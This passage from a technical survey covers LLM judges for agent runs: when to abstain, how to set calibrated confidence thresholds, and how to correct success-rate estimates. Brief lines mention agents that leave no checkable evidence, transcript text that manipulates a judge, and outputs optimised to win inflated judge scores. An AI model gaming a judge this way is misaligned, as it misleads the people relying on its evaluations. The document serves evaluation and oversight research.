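VeriCUA gave a verdict on 45% of the AndroidWorld runs when it had access only to the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. In both cases, it passed three of the 41 failed runs.

Repeating the same kind of inspection helped much less. In another AndroidWorld test, the best single pass decided 77% of runs, and three ordinary passes together decided 78%. Adding a pass that could examine images raised the share to 87%.

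A judge can decide more cases without becoming more accurate. On recorded runs from WebArena, adding text outlines of the pages to the screenshots raised the share of runs that VeriCUA could settle from 33% to 75%. Its overall accuracy, including the quick verdicts it used for the remaining runs, stayed at 80%. The additional decisions therefore seem to have been no more accurate than the quick verdicts they replaced.

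Requiring proof of failure also reduces the number of failures a team can use. In a larger set of WebArena recordings, 88% of the quick "fail" verdicts were right. VeriCUA's full search confirmed only about half of those verdicts, and 92% of the confirmed ones were right.

### What other systems do when the evidence runs out

Other systems turn an undecided result into a score or a forced answer. Which policy is best depends on what the verdict is for.

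| System | If the evidence doesn't settle the matter | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA, on a live machine | No verdict | Choosing training runs, or sending unclear cases to a person |
| Sauron | "Unmet", with a missing-evidence marker | Rewards that should not pay for unproven work |
| SelfSuite | A score of 0.5, with a flag | Deciding whether an agent should try again |
| *ShellBench* | "Unresolved", counted as not passing | Ranking agents under one rule |
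| SCOUT | A forced choice, with a warning that missing proof isn't failure | Checking a machine that the judge can still inspect |

Sanayei and colleagues instruct Sauron never to abstain. If Sauron can't verify a criterion, it marks the criterion unmet, adds the marker and writes a note telling human reviewers what is missing or what is wrong with the criterion. If it finds that the agent failed, it should cite verified evidence of the failure. The full record therefore distinguishes criteria that Sauron couldn't verify from failures supported by evidence, but a team that exports only the verdicts will lose this distinction.

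Sauron's default suits training because it withholds rewards for unproven work. But an agent can do everything right and get no credit because the harness lost the record. A team should check how often the marker appears before using the scores as rewards.

A retry decision can tolerate more uncertainty. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfSuite, in which an agent's underlying model designs a small set of judges that decide whether the agent should retry. If SelfSuite can't read the state of the environment, the judges that need it return 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a missing observation can't cause SelfSuite to reject an attempt. This policy had little effect in the paper's AppWorld tests, where the state was unreadable in fewer than 1% of cases.

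A score of 0.5 isn't always neutral. Suppose the pass mark is 0.6, one judge gives an attempt 0.9, and another gives it 0.5 because it couldn't read the state. The attempt passes with 0.7 if SelfSuite averages the scores, but fails if it takes the lowest. SelfSuite's designs can use either rule, and the model chooses which.

In *ShellBench*, a run is unresolved if the judge marks no requirement as failed but at least one as ambiguous. Counting these runs as not passing is reasonable for a ranking, because every agent faces the same rule and none gains by leaving its work impossible to check. The pass rate then includes only runs the judge found successful, so the true success rate could be higher.

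SCOUT's judge must answer either "success" or "failure". Chen and colleagues instruct it to try a different check if one is inconclusive, and not to treat missing proof that the agent acted as proof of failure. The second instruction makes sense on a live machine, where the final state matters more than whether the judge saw the agent create it. But they also tell the judge to be extremely cautious before declaring success, so it is unclear what it should answer if every check is inconclusive. Allowing the judge to decline to give a verdict would solve this.

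### Judges may not use the option

A judge that is allowed to abstain may still answer almost every time. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models graded answers to German medical exam questions. Language models had written five answers to each of the 3,800 questions. Graders could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

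The physicians abstained more often on questions they rated as harder, but most of the models almost never abstained. The table shows the median physician and five of the models. Agreement means agreement with the physicians' majority view on a shared set of 200 questions.

| Grader | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.7% | 13.7% | 0.71 |
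| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% | 0.33 |

Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. The two that agreed most closely with the physicians never abstained, although Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the majority on about 12% of answers. The two that abstained most were the worst graders, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, abstained less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

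The instructions may explain part of the difference. The prompt described each model as medically knowledgeable and then allowed it to abstain only if it lacked medical expertise, so it had little reason to abstain. The models also ran with little or no reasoning. In the experiments by Sheshanarayana and Goli, judges that were told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient often did.

The physicians aren't a perfect standard either. On the hardest questions, the middle half of them had abstention rates from 7% to 41%. The study also didn't test whether people or models abstained on the answers they would have graded wrongly. It shows that models and experts can differ in how they use the option to abstain, but not how often a judge of agent transcripts should use it.

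In *ShellBench*, only 11 of 53,100 agent runs were unresolved. But when Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Unless those 40 were unusually difficult, the judge gave inconsistent verdicts far more often than it marked a run as unresolved.

A team therefore shouldn't rely on the judge to flag uncertain verdicts. The team can run the judge more than once and treat disagreement between runs as an abstention. It can also follow VeriCUA's approach, in which the model gathers and interprets the evidence but a program applies the rules for abstaining.

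### Does abstention let a judge avoid hard cases?

A judge can raise its accuracy by answering only easy runs. Suppose it is right on 95% of 80 easy runs and 50% of 20 hard ones. If it answers every time, its accuracy is 86%. If it abstains on all the hard runs, its accuracy on the rest is 95%, and a team that saw only this second figure would wrongly think the judge had become better at judging.

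VeriCUA's rules make this selection likely, because a run succeeds only if every hard requirement is met. If VeriCUA had an independent 95% chance of settling each requirement, it would settle all of them 86% of the time on a task with three requirements, but only 60% of the time on a task with ten. Sun and colleagues found that VeriCUA recognised fewer successes as the number of hard requirements grew. Its accuracy on decided runs may therefore overstate its accuracy on tasks with many requirements.

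Still, abstaining on a hard case can be the right decision. VeriCUA was wrong on 5% to 11% of the runs it decided. If it had given every undecided run on a benchmark the same verdict, whichever was more often correct, it would have been wrong on 26% of them on ScienceBoard, about 30% on AndroidWorld and 47% on OSWorld. A person who can review only some of the runs would do well to start with the undecided ones.

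Whether abstention is useful or evasive depends on which runs the judge leaves undecided. Philipp and colleagues recommend assessing agreement and coverage together and checking whether errors are concentrated in the cases where a grader abstains. A team can do this by having people label a random sample of undecided runs and by comparing judges on the same runs. It should also break coverage down by agent and task type. If the judge decides 90% of one agent's runs and 60% of another's, the agents' accuracy on decided runs may reflect different mixes of easy and hard tasks.

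Incentives can make a judge abstain too often or too rarely. A judge rewarded only for accuracy on the runs it decides benefits from deciding very few. The training rewards for VeriCUA-4B, the unrelated judge described earlier, penalised an unresolved verdict more than a wrong one, so even a judge that was certain to be wrong would do better by answering. Abstention is worthwhile in training only if the penalty for an unresolved verdict is smaller than the penalty for a wrong one.

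## Setting the confidence threshold for a verdict

VeriCUA abstains when evidence is missing, but a judge can also have all the available evidence and still be uncertain what it shows. If the judge can estimate the probability that the run succeeded, the harm each possible mistake would do determines when it should abstain.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a run succeeded. In the simplest case, the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict, d for an abstention, and 0 for a correct verdict. The expected penalty is then 1 − p for passing the run and p for failing it. Under Chow's rule, the judge should give the likelier verdict if the chance that it is wrong is at most d, and abstain otherwise. If d is 0.2, the judge should give a verdict only when it is at least 80% sure. If d is 0.5 or more, the judge should never abstain, because the likelier of two verdicts is wrong at most half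 the time.

False passes and false fails rarely do equal harm. In the hotel example, a false pass leaves the customer paying for a room, while a false fail makes somebody check a cancellation that went through. Let A be the loss from a false pass, B the loss from a false fail and C the loss from an abstention.

- Passing the run costs A(1 − p) on average, which is no more than C when p ≥ 1 − C/A.
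- Failing the run costs Bp on average, which is no more than C when p ≤ C/B.

Suppose a false pass carries a loss of 10, a false fail a loss of 2, and an abstention a loss of 1 because a person has to check the run. The judge should pass a run that is at least 90% likely to have succeeded, fail one that is at most 50% likely to have succeeded, and abstain in between.

| Chance of success | Cost of passing | Cost of failing | Cost of abstaining | Best choice |
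|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Pass |
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 | Abstain |
| 60% | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1 | Abstain |
| 30% | 7.0 | 0.6 | 1 | Fail |

Even when a run has an 80% chance of having succeeded, failing it would cost less on average than passing it. The range of probabilities in which the judge should abstain shrinks as C, the cost of a human check, rises. It disappears when C reaches AB/(A + B), about 1.67 here. The judge should then pass every run with at least an 83% chance of success and fail the rest.

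The rule assumes that the person who checks the run judges it correctly. A team can also use the rule to set different thresholds for different tasks. If a false pass on a large payment cost 100 instead of 10, the judge would need 99% confidence to pass the run.

### Where the probability comes from

The rule works only if the judge's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the runs it gives a 90% chance of success do succeed.

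| Source | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The judge writes a probability next to its verdict | Usually too high |
| Token probability | A program reads how strongly the model favoured the word "success" over "fail" | Often close to 0 or 1 |
| Repeated samples | The judge grades the run several times, and the share of passes is the probability | Misses errors the judge makes every time |
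| Agreement among judges | Several models grade the run | Models share errors |
| Calibrated classifier | A program learns from labelled runs how scores relate to real outcomes | Needs labels from similar runs |

Results differ on which source of confidence estimates is best. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a judge on 490 pairs of answers and found that its stated probabilities were off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 27 for token probabilities. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that stated confidence was generally too high, while confidence estimated from repeated samples was too high for Llama models and too low for Qwen 32B.

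*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on the web agent runs labelled by Lù and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 had an AUROC of 0.905 when it reasoned and then stated a probability, but only 0.686 when scored by its share of votes over ten samples. That share has only 11 possible values, so it can't distinguish between runs that get the same unanimous vote. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.922 with a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on labelled runs, but only 0.753 with GPT-4o.

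A team can correct a judge's probabilities with labelled runs. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each probability by a number fitted to the labels. If that number is 2, a stated 95% becomes 81%. Scaling doesn't change how the judge ranks the runs, so, as Gan and colleagues point out, recalibration can't fix a judge that ranks them badly.

### Why a repeated mistake looks like confidence

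Repeated samples measure a judge's repeatability, not its validity. Im's judge, for example, repeated its verdict on 98.2% of episodes but was often wrong.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, and the judge can't detect the fault in 10 of the 20 failures. The judge grades every run ten times, always passing the 80 successes and these 10 failures, and always failing the other 10. Only 80 of the 90 unanimous passes are right, or 89%, so with the costs above, the judge shouldn't pass any of those 90 runs. Grading each run a thousand times wouldn't change this.

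Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each passed 20% of failed runs and their errors were independent, all three would pass only 0.8% of failed runs. If they made identical errors, all three would pass 20%. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) had four judges from four laboratories grade short factual answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

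A team therefore needs labelled runs to find out how often unanimous verdicts are right, whether they come from one judge or several.

### Error against coverage

Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among decided runs, but it also lowers coverage. To see the trade-off, a team can sort labelled runs by the judge's confidence in its verdict, count the errors above each possible threshold, and plot the error rate against coverage. Here is an invented example with 200 labelled runs.

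| Minimum confidence | Runs decided | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Error rate | Upper bound on true error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 30% | 1 | 2% | 6% | 29 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 50% | 4 | 4% | 8% | 24 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 75% | 12 | 8% | 12% | 22 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100% | 30 | 15% | 19% | 30 |

The last column is the total of 1 for each wrong verdict and 0.2 for each abstention. It is lowest at a threshold of 0.80, as Chow's rule predicts. If wrong passes and wrong fails are not equally harmful, the team should draw separate curves for passes and fails, because each needs its own threshold.

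A team might instead want at most 10% of decided runs to be wrong. The observed error rate at 0.80 is 8%, but a different sample could have given a higher rate. The upper bound is the highest true error rate compatible with the sample at 90% confidence. It is 12% at 0.80 and 8% at 0.90, so the team should choose 0.90, although this reduces coverage by 25 points compared with 0.80.

Bounds like these require a fair number of labels. If the judge makes no errors on n decided runs, the bound is 1 − 0.1^(1/n), which first falls to 10% when n is 22. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so each test must be stricter. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) calculates that a team testing 20 thresholds this way needs at least 51 decided runs without an error. If the judge is wrong on 5% of the decided runs, the team needs about 195. The team has to label more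 runs than this in total, because runs below the threshold don't count.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for choosing a threshold with a formal guarantee. The judges in the paper picked the better of two chat answers or two summaries; they did not grade agent runs. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the human choice.

Setting the threshold first required a better measure of confidence. When GPT-4 Turbo compared chat answers, its stated confidence and its token probabilities both differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. In the alternative method, called simulated annotators, the model sees a few past choices by one annotator and predicts that person's choice on a new pair of answers. The method repeats this with examples from other annotators, usually five annotators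 in all, and averages the probabilities. Confidence is low if the predictions conflict. This method reduced the average gap to 9.5 points.

When the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, the gap was still only 11.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on imitating real people, and much of it probably came from varying the examples and averaging the results.

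The researchers chose a threshold using a calibration set, which in most tests contained 500 pairs with human labels. A program starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound is within the target, the program tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. In the table above, it would accept 0.95 and 0.90, then stop at 0.80. Because the order is fixed and one failure ends the search, the program doesn't need a stricter test for each threshold.

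The guarantee is:

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here λ is the threshold, α is the permitted error rate, and δ is the chance of drawing a misleading calibration set. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of calibration sets should produce a threshold at which the judge agrees with people at least 85% of the time. The 85% is an average over all pairs the judge decides, so the judge could do much worse on one type of pair.

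The method also saves money by starting with a cheap judge. Mistral-7B grades each pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. The system abstains if GPT-4 Turbo's confidence is below its threshold too. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs that earlier judges left undecided. Each test uses a third of δ, which preserves the guarantee for the whole system.

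The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| | Summaries, 90% target | Chat answers, 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Splits that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Share of evaluations by GPT-4 Turbo | 43.5% | 17.5% |
| Splits that met the target when GPT-4 Turbo's threshold came from the observed error rate alone | 47.5% | 54.4% |

Without the upper bound (last row), GPT-4 Turbo had similar coverage but met the target only about half the time.

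The cost depends on the number of simulated annotators. For chat answers with the 85% target, the system with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as grading every pair with one GPT-4 call. With one simulated annotator, it cost 66% as much as the GPT-4 calls, and coverage fell only slightly, to 60.9%. With an 80% target and one simulated annotator, it cost 22% as much, decided 77.6% of pairs and agreed with people on 80.2% of those. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of all pairs. These figures exclude the cost of having people grade the undecided pairs.

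### From chat answers to agent runs

Later work applied similar tests to tasks closer to those of agents. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) used an LLM judge to grade answers to factual questions. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and grades the answer again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure. On one benchmark, with a permitted error rate of 20%, a 14-billion-parameter judge settled about 45% of the answers without searching. The basic method chooses the best of many pairs of thresholds, but its proof covers only a pair fixed in advance. A team that wants the guarantee should use the stricter version also reported in the paper.

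Gan and colleagues extended the approach to agent runs and found a further problem. Developers often have agents attempt the same task several times, and these attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so eight attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. On a set of simple web tasks with eight attempts each and a permitted error rate of 20%, the standard test allowed a judge to decide 98% of runs. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, the error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the resamples, which the test was meant to limit to 5%. They saw this failure in only one collection and couldn't reproduce it in simulations.

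Their alternative repeatedly resamples whole tasks and accepts a threshold only if the error rate stays within the limit in nearly all resamples. This method is approximate and has no exact proof, but it worked in simulations with as few as 20 tasks. The table shows the share of runs that each judge could automatically mark as failed with at most 10% of those verdicts wrong.

| Judge | Web tasks | Customer service (τ²-bench) |
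|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stated probability | 70.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stated probability | 49.7% | 0% |
| Trained 4-billion-parameter judge, token probability | 58.5% | 29.7% |

The judges could rarely pass runs automatically under the same kind of limit, so the method mostly saves people from reviewing failures. They still have to confirm the successes. On one set of code repairs, the trained judge couldn't decide any runs at the 10% limit because the outcome depended on hidden tests whose results weren't in the transcript.

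### E-valuator: raising an alarm during a run

A judge can also score an agent after each step, which lets a developer stop a failing run early. But each check is another chance for a successful run to get a bad score. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that limits the false alarm rate, the share of successful runs that the test flags at least once.

After step t, the test compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

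Mₜ = P(scores so far | run fails) / P(scores so far | run succeeds)

A classifier trained on labelled runs estimates this ratio. If gₜ is its estimate of the chance of success and π is the agent's overall success rate, then:

Mₜ = (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π)

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks, but the scores so far in a run suggest a 20% chance of success. The likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 4 × 1.5 = 6, so these scores are six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

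To set the alarm threshold, a program finds the highest ratio reached in each successful calibration run. For a 10% false alarm rate, it chooses a value that about 10% of these maximums exceed, then adds a margin for sampling error. Using each run's maximum accounts for checking the ratio repeatedly during a run. The program needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs, where α is the target false alarm rate and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate exceeds it. If both are 0.1, the minimum is 22 runs. In practice, a few hundred labelled runs worked well.

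Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of maths problems and three sets of questions. Two of the three agents used tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 stated a probability of success after each tool call. The third agent, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step, and a model trained to grade reasoning steps scored it. E-valuator stayed within the permitted false alarm rate on all six datasets. The table gives results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with the false alarm rate limited to 40%.

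| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any run whose score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A 40% limit is loose, and stopping 31% of successful runs would be unacceptable in many services. On the MATH dataset, stopping flagged runs cut token use by 16% but lowered the agent's accuracy from 57% to 49%. The method makes better use of the judge's scores, but they were only moderately informative, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70. None of the tasks required the agent to change anything outside itself, such as a booking.

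Calibrated probabilities don't limit false alarms by themselves. Suppose a judge gives 19,800 runs a 0.5% chance of success and 200 runs a 50% chance, and both figures are accurate. About 99 runs in the first group succeed and 100 in the second. If the judge flags every run with a chance of success below 1% as a failure, it flags about half of all successful runs. This threshold might still be right under the cost rule, since nearly all the flagged runs failed. A team has to decide whether to limit the share of flags that are wrong or the share of successful runs that are flagged.

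A limit on false alarms also doesn't restrict how many failed runs go unflagged. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping success and failure in the test would limit missed failures instead.

### When the agent, the tasks or the judge change

These guarantees assume that future runs resemble the calibration runs. A change of agent can break this assumption even if the judge works exactly as before. Suppose a score of 90% is accurate for an agent that succeeds half the time. A weaker agent succeeds on 20% of its tasks, and the judge scores its successes and failures in the same way. A score of 90% now means only a 69% chance of success. The judge should abstain, with a penalty of 1, but the old threshold would pass the run, with an expected penalty of about 3.1.

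Some changes do less damage. When Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on answers from one group of chat models and tested it on answers from another, it still met the 85% target in 91% of splits, though coverage was only 55.4%.

Balaji found much worse results when he applied thresholds to harder tasks. He set thresholds for accepting small models' answers to school maths problems, using signals such as token probabilities instead of an LLM judge, then applied them to other benchmarks. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 comparisons where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

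A new judge model or prompt can change what a score of 90% means, so the old threshold may no longer apply. If a vendor updates the model without changing its name, the team may not notice.

Optimising against the judge causes a different problem, because it favours outputs that the judge scores too highly. Balaji tested a mild version by taking the highest-scoring of 32 answers to each problem. In the worst of four cases, error among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. In another, it didn't rise.

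Training can also turn a judge's partial bias into a firm rule. Yue and Vance trained small models to answer questions or say "I don't know", with a judge's verdict as the reward. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then refused to name 98% of the capitals of this kind that it had known before training. This did not show in its overall accuracy or abstention rate.

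Wrong answers that a lenient judge rewarded mostly didn't spread to new questions. But an agent trained against a judge may produce a mix of runs that differs from the calibration set, so a team should check each type of task separately.

### What recalibration requires

Recalibrating for a new setting requires new labels, because unlabelled runs can't guarantee calibration there, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. If two settings look identical without labels, but 25% of runs succeed in one and 75% in the other, any single estimate of the success rate must be off by at least 25 points in one of them.

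A few labels can still improve the probabilities. Afrin and Shihab moved judges between eight types of task, including maths, summaries and code, and compared corrections fitted to 16 labels from the new task with those fitted to 24 from the old one. Temperature scaling, which fits one number, made the probabilities worse in 9% of cases with the new labels and 13% with the old. Platt scaling, which fits two, made them worse in 12% and 34%. However, 16 labels are too few to guarantee a 10% error limit, which requires 22 decided runs without an error even for a single threshold.

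The new labels should come from a random sample that includes runs on which the judge abstained. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a system that updates its threshold as people or programs check outcomes. If they check only the cases the system decided, the results don't show whether a more permissive threshold would be safe. Checking a random share of all cases avoids this problem and takes less work than checking every case. For agent runs, the sample should cover many tasks, because repeated attempts at a few tasks add little information.

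If the sample is too small or the judge too weak, the test may find no acceptable threshold. A team shouldn't keep drawing new samples until one succeeds, because the guarantee limits how often the procedure produces a bad threshold across all samples, and finding no threshold counts as a safe result. If only 10% of samples produce a threshold and δ is 0.1, every one of those thresholds could be bad without breaking the guarantee. In one of Balaji's simulations, the test found a threshold in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds led to an error rate above the permitted level.

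## Reporting results when some runs are undecided and some verdicts are wrong

### How undecided runs change a score

Suppose a judge grades 200 runs by one agent. It passes 100, fails 60 and leaves 40 undecided.

| Treatment of undecided runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 100/200 | 50% |
| Drop them | 100/160 | 62.5% |
| Count them as successes | 140/200 | 70% |

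If the other 160 verdicts are right, the agent's true success rate on these runs is between 50% and 70%. Dropping the undecided runs assumes that they succeeded as often as the rest, which would mean 25 of the 40 succeeded. But in VeriCUA's results, undecided runs failed more often than other runs on one benchmark and less often on another.

Dropping undecided runs can also reward an agent for leaving no evidence. If 20 of the 60 failures had been impossible to check, the score would have risen to 100/140, or 71%, although the agent had done no better. The lower bound would have stayed at 50%.

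*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a simulated example in which 20% of runs were of a type on which nobody had measured the judge's accuracy. The true rate was 52.5%, within the bounds of 44.5% and 64.5%. Extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, below the lower bound.

People can narrow the range by checking a random sample of the undecided runs. Suppose they check 20 of the 40 and find 8 successes. The best estimate is then 16 successes among the 40, which makes the score 58%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 62%. The sample has to be random because the runs that are easiest to settle may not be typical.

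### Correcting for wrong verdicts

These bounds assume the judge's verdicts are right. If some are wrong, a team can estimate the true success rate with the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Let θ be the true success rate, s the judge's recall (also called its true positive rate) and f its false positive rate. The judge's pass rate, p, is the sum of the right and wrong passes:

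p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p − f)/(s − f)

If a judge with a 90% true positive rate and a 20% false positive rate passes 34% of runs, the corrected success rate is (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 20%. This matches the true success rate of the weak agent in the earlier example, which succeeded in 20 of 100 runs while the judge passed 34.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this corrected rate with a confidence interval. The interval has to allow for uncertainty in s and f as well as p. If the false positive rate were actually 25% instead of 20%, the same pass rate would imply a success rate of 14%.

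Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of the corrected rate. For n judged runs, and a judge tested on m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, it is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

The table applies this to the example, with 1,000 judged runs.

| Labelled runs used to test the judge | 95% interval for the 20% estimate |
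|---|---|
| 50 successes and 50 failures | 6% to 34% |
| 200 successes and 200 failures | 12% to 28% |
| 500 successes and 500 failures | 14% to 26% |
| Error rates known exactly | 16% to 24% |

Grading more runs with the judge would barely narrow the first interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 labelled failures.

Chen and colleagues also show that prediction-powered inference (PPI) has a smaller variance. PPI takes the judge's overall pass rate and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated success on the labelled runs. A refined version, PPI++, relies less on the judge when its verdicts are less informative. Suppose people label 100 random runs by the agent in the example, and the judge grades another 1,000. The formulas give these margins of error:

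| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±11.5 points |
| PPI | ±8.4 points |
| Human labels alone | ±7.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.5 points |

With these numbers, a team would do better to report the human labels alone than to use Rogan–Gladen. The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the labelled runs can come from other agents, so a new agent needs no new labels. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every agent.

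### When the correction fails

Suppose a team measures the judge's error rates on agent A and uses them to correct the scores of both A and B, but B's successful runs are harder for the judge to recognise.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 30% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Judge's pass rate | 34% | 32% |
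| Corrected with A's error rates | 20% | 17% |

B is the better agent but gets the lower corrected score. Ameur and colleagues show that the error in B's corrected score is [θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(f′ − f)]/(s − f), where θ is B's true success rate and s′ and f′ are the judge's actual rates on B. Here the error is 0.3 × (−0.3)/0.7, or about −13 points.

Hiding the agents' names from the judge doesn't prevent this, because different agents produce different kinds of runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the runs in *AgentRewardBench*, in which three judges passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of all runs, but only 18% to 48% of those in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs can differ in other ways.

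*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that one judge reversed the ranking of two real models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

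The judge in that test barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so s − f was only 0.09. The correction divides by this difference, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Im's judge on τ²-bench similarly passed unsuccessful episodes almost as often as successful ones, so an error of one point in its pass rate would become about 16 points after correction.

The correction also can't recover information missing from the judge's verdicts. The release gate that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged nothing in one batch of conversations, although people had confirmed defects in it. The formula converts that flag rate of zero into an estimated defect rate of zero or less.

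Errors in the human labels carry over too, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. In the 20% example, if people mislabelled a random 5% of runs, the judge's true positive rate would appear to be 78% instead of 90%, because some of the runs that people labelled successes and the judge failed would really be failures.

### Checking a random sample of every agent's runs

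A team can have people check random samples of each agent's passed, failed and undecided runs. This accounts for both wrong and missing verdicts without relying on error rates measured elsewhere. The table continues the example of 200 runs.

| Judge's verdict | Runs | Checked by people | Found to have succeeded | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 100 | 50 | 45 | 90 |
| Fail | 60 | 30 | 3 | 6 |
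| Undecided | 40 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 56 | 112 |

The estimated success rate is 112/200, or 56%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 61%. This estimate requires no assumption about how the judge performs on other agents.

Ameur and colleagues recommend a more flexible version of this approach. A model predicts each run's chance of success from the judge's verdict and features such as length, and people check runs chosen at random with known probabilities. The method uses the errors found in the checked runs to correct the average prediction, giving more weight to runs that were less likely to be chosen. Inaccurate predictions widen the confidence interval but don't bias the result.

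In a simulation with four agents, the ordinary correction never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and its average error for one agent reached 24.5 points. Random checking kept that error below 0.3 points. Both results come from partly artificial data, and the method still needs testing on real agents with live judges.

If the only question is which of two agents is better, people can compare them directly on the same tasks. In a case study from *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting the judge's scores moved the result in the right direction, but the interval was too wide for the corrected scores to replace direct paired ratings.

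### Combining a judge with a fixed check

A team can also reduce wrong passes by requiring a run to pass both the judge and a fixed check, such as a test suite. A failed run then passes only if both wrongly pass it, so the combination can't pass more failed runs than the fixed check would alone. But it fails every good run that either the judge or the fixed check fails.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this result for software that lets an agent finish a step only when an independent check passes. The proof requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy. The result reverses if passing either check alone is enough.

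Suppose the fixed check passes 30% of failed runs and fails 5% of successful ones, while the judge passes 20% of failed runs and fails 10% of successful ones. The exact results of using both depend on how often they err on the same runs.

| Rule | Failed runs passed | Good runs failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed check alone | 30% | 5% |
| Both must pass | 0% to 20% | 10% to 15% |
| Either may pass | 30% to 50% | 0% to 5% |

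Requiring a run to pass both the judge and the test suite also limits the damage if text in the transcript manipulates the judge, because the run must still pass the tests.

The guarantee is only as useful as the fixed check. For a read-only task, a database comparison passes every run that changes nothing, so the judge has to catch all the other faults. Retries also weaken the protection. If each bad attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of five bad attempts would pass 41% of the time.

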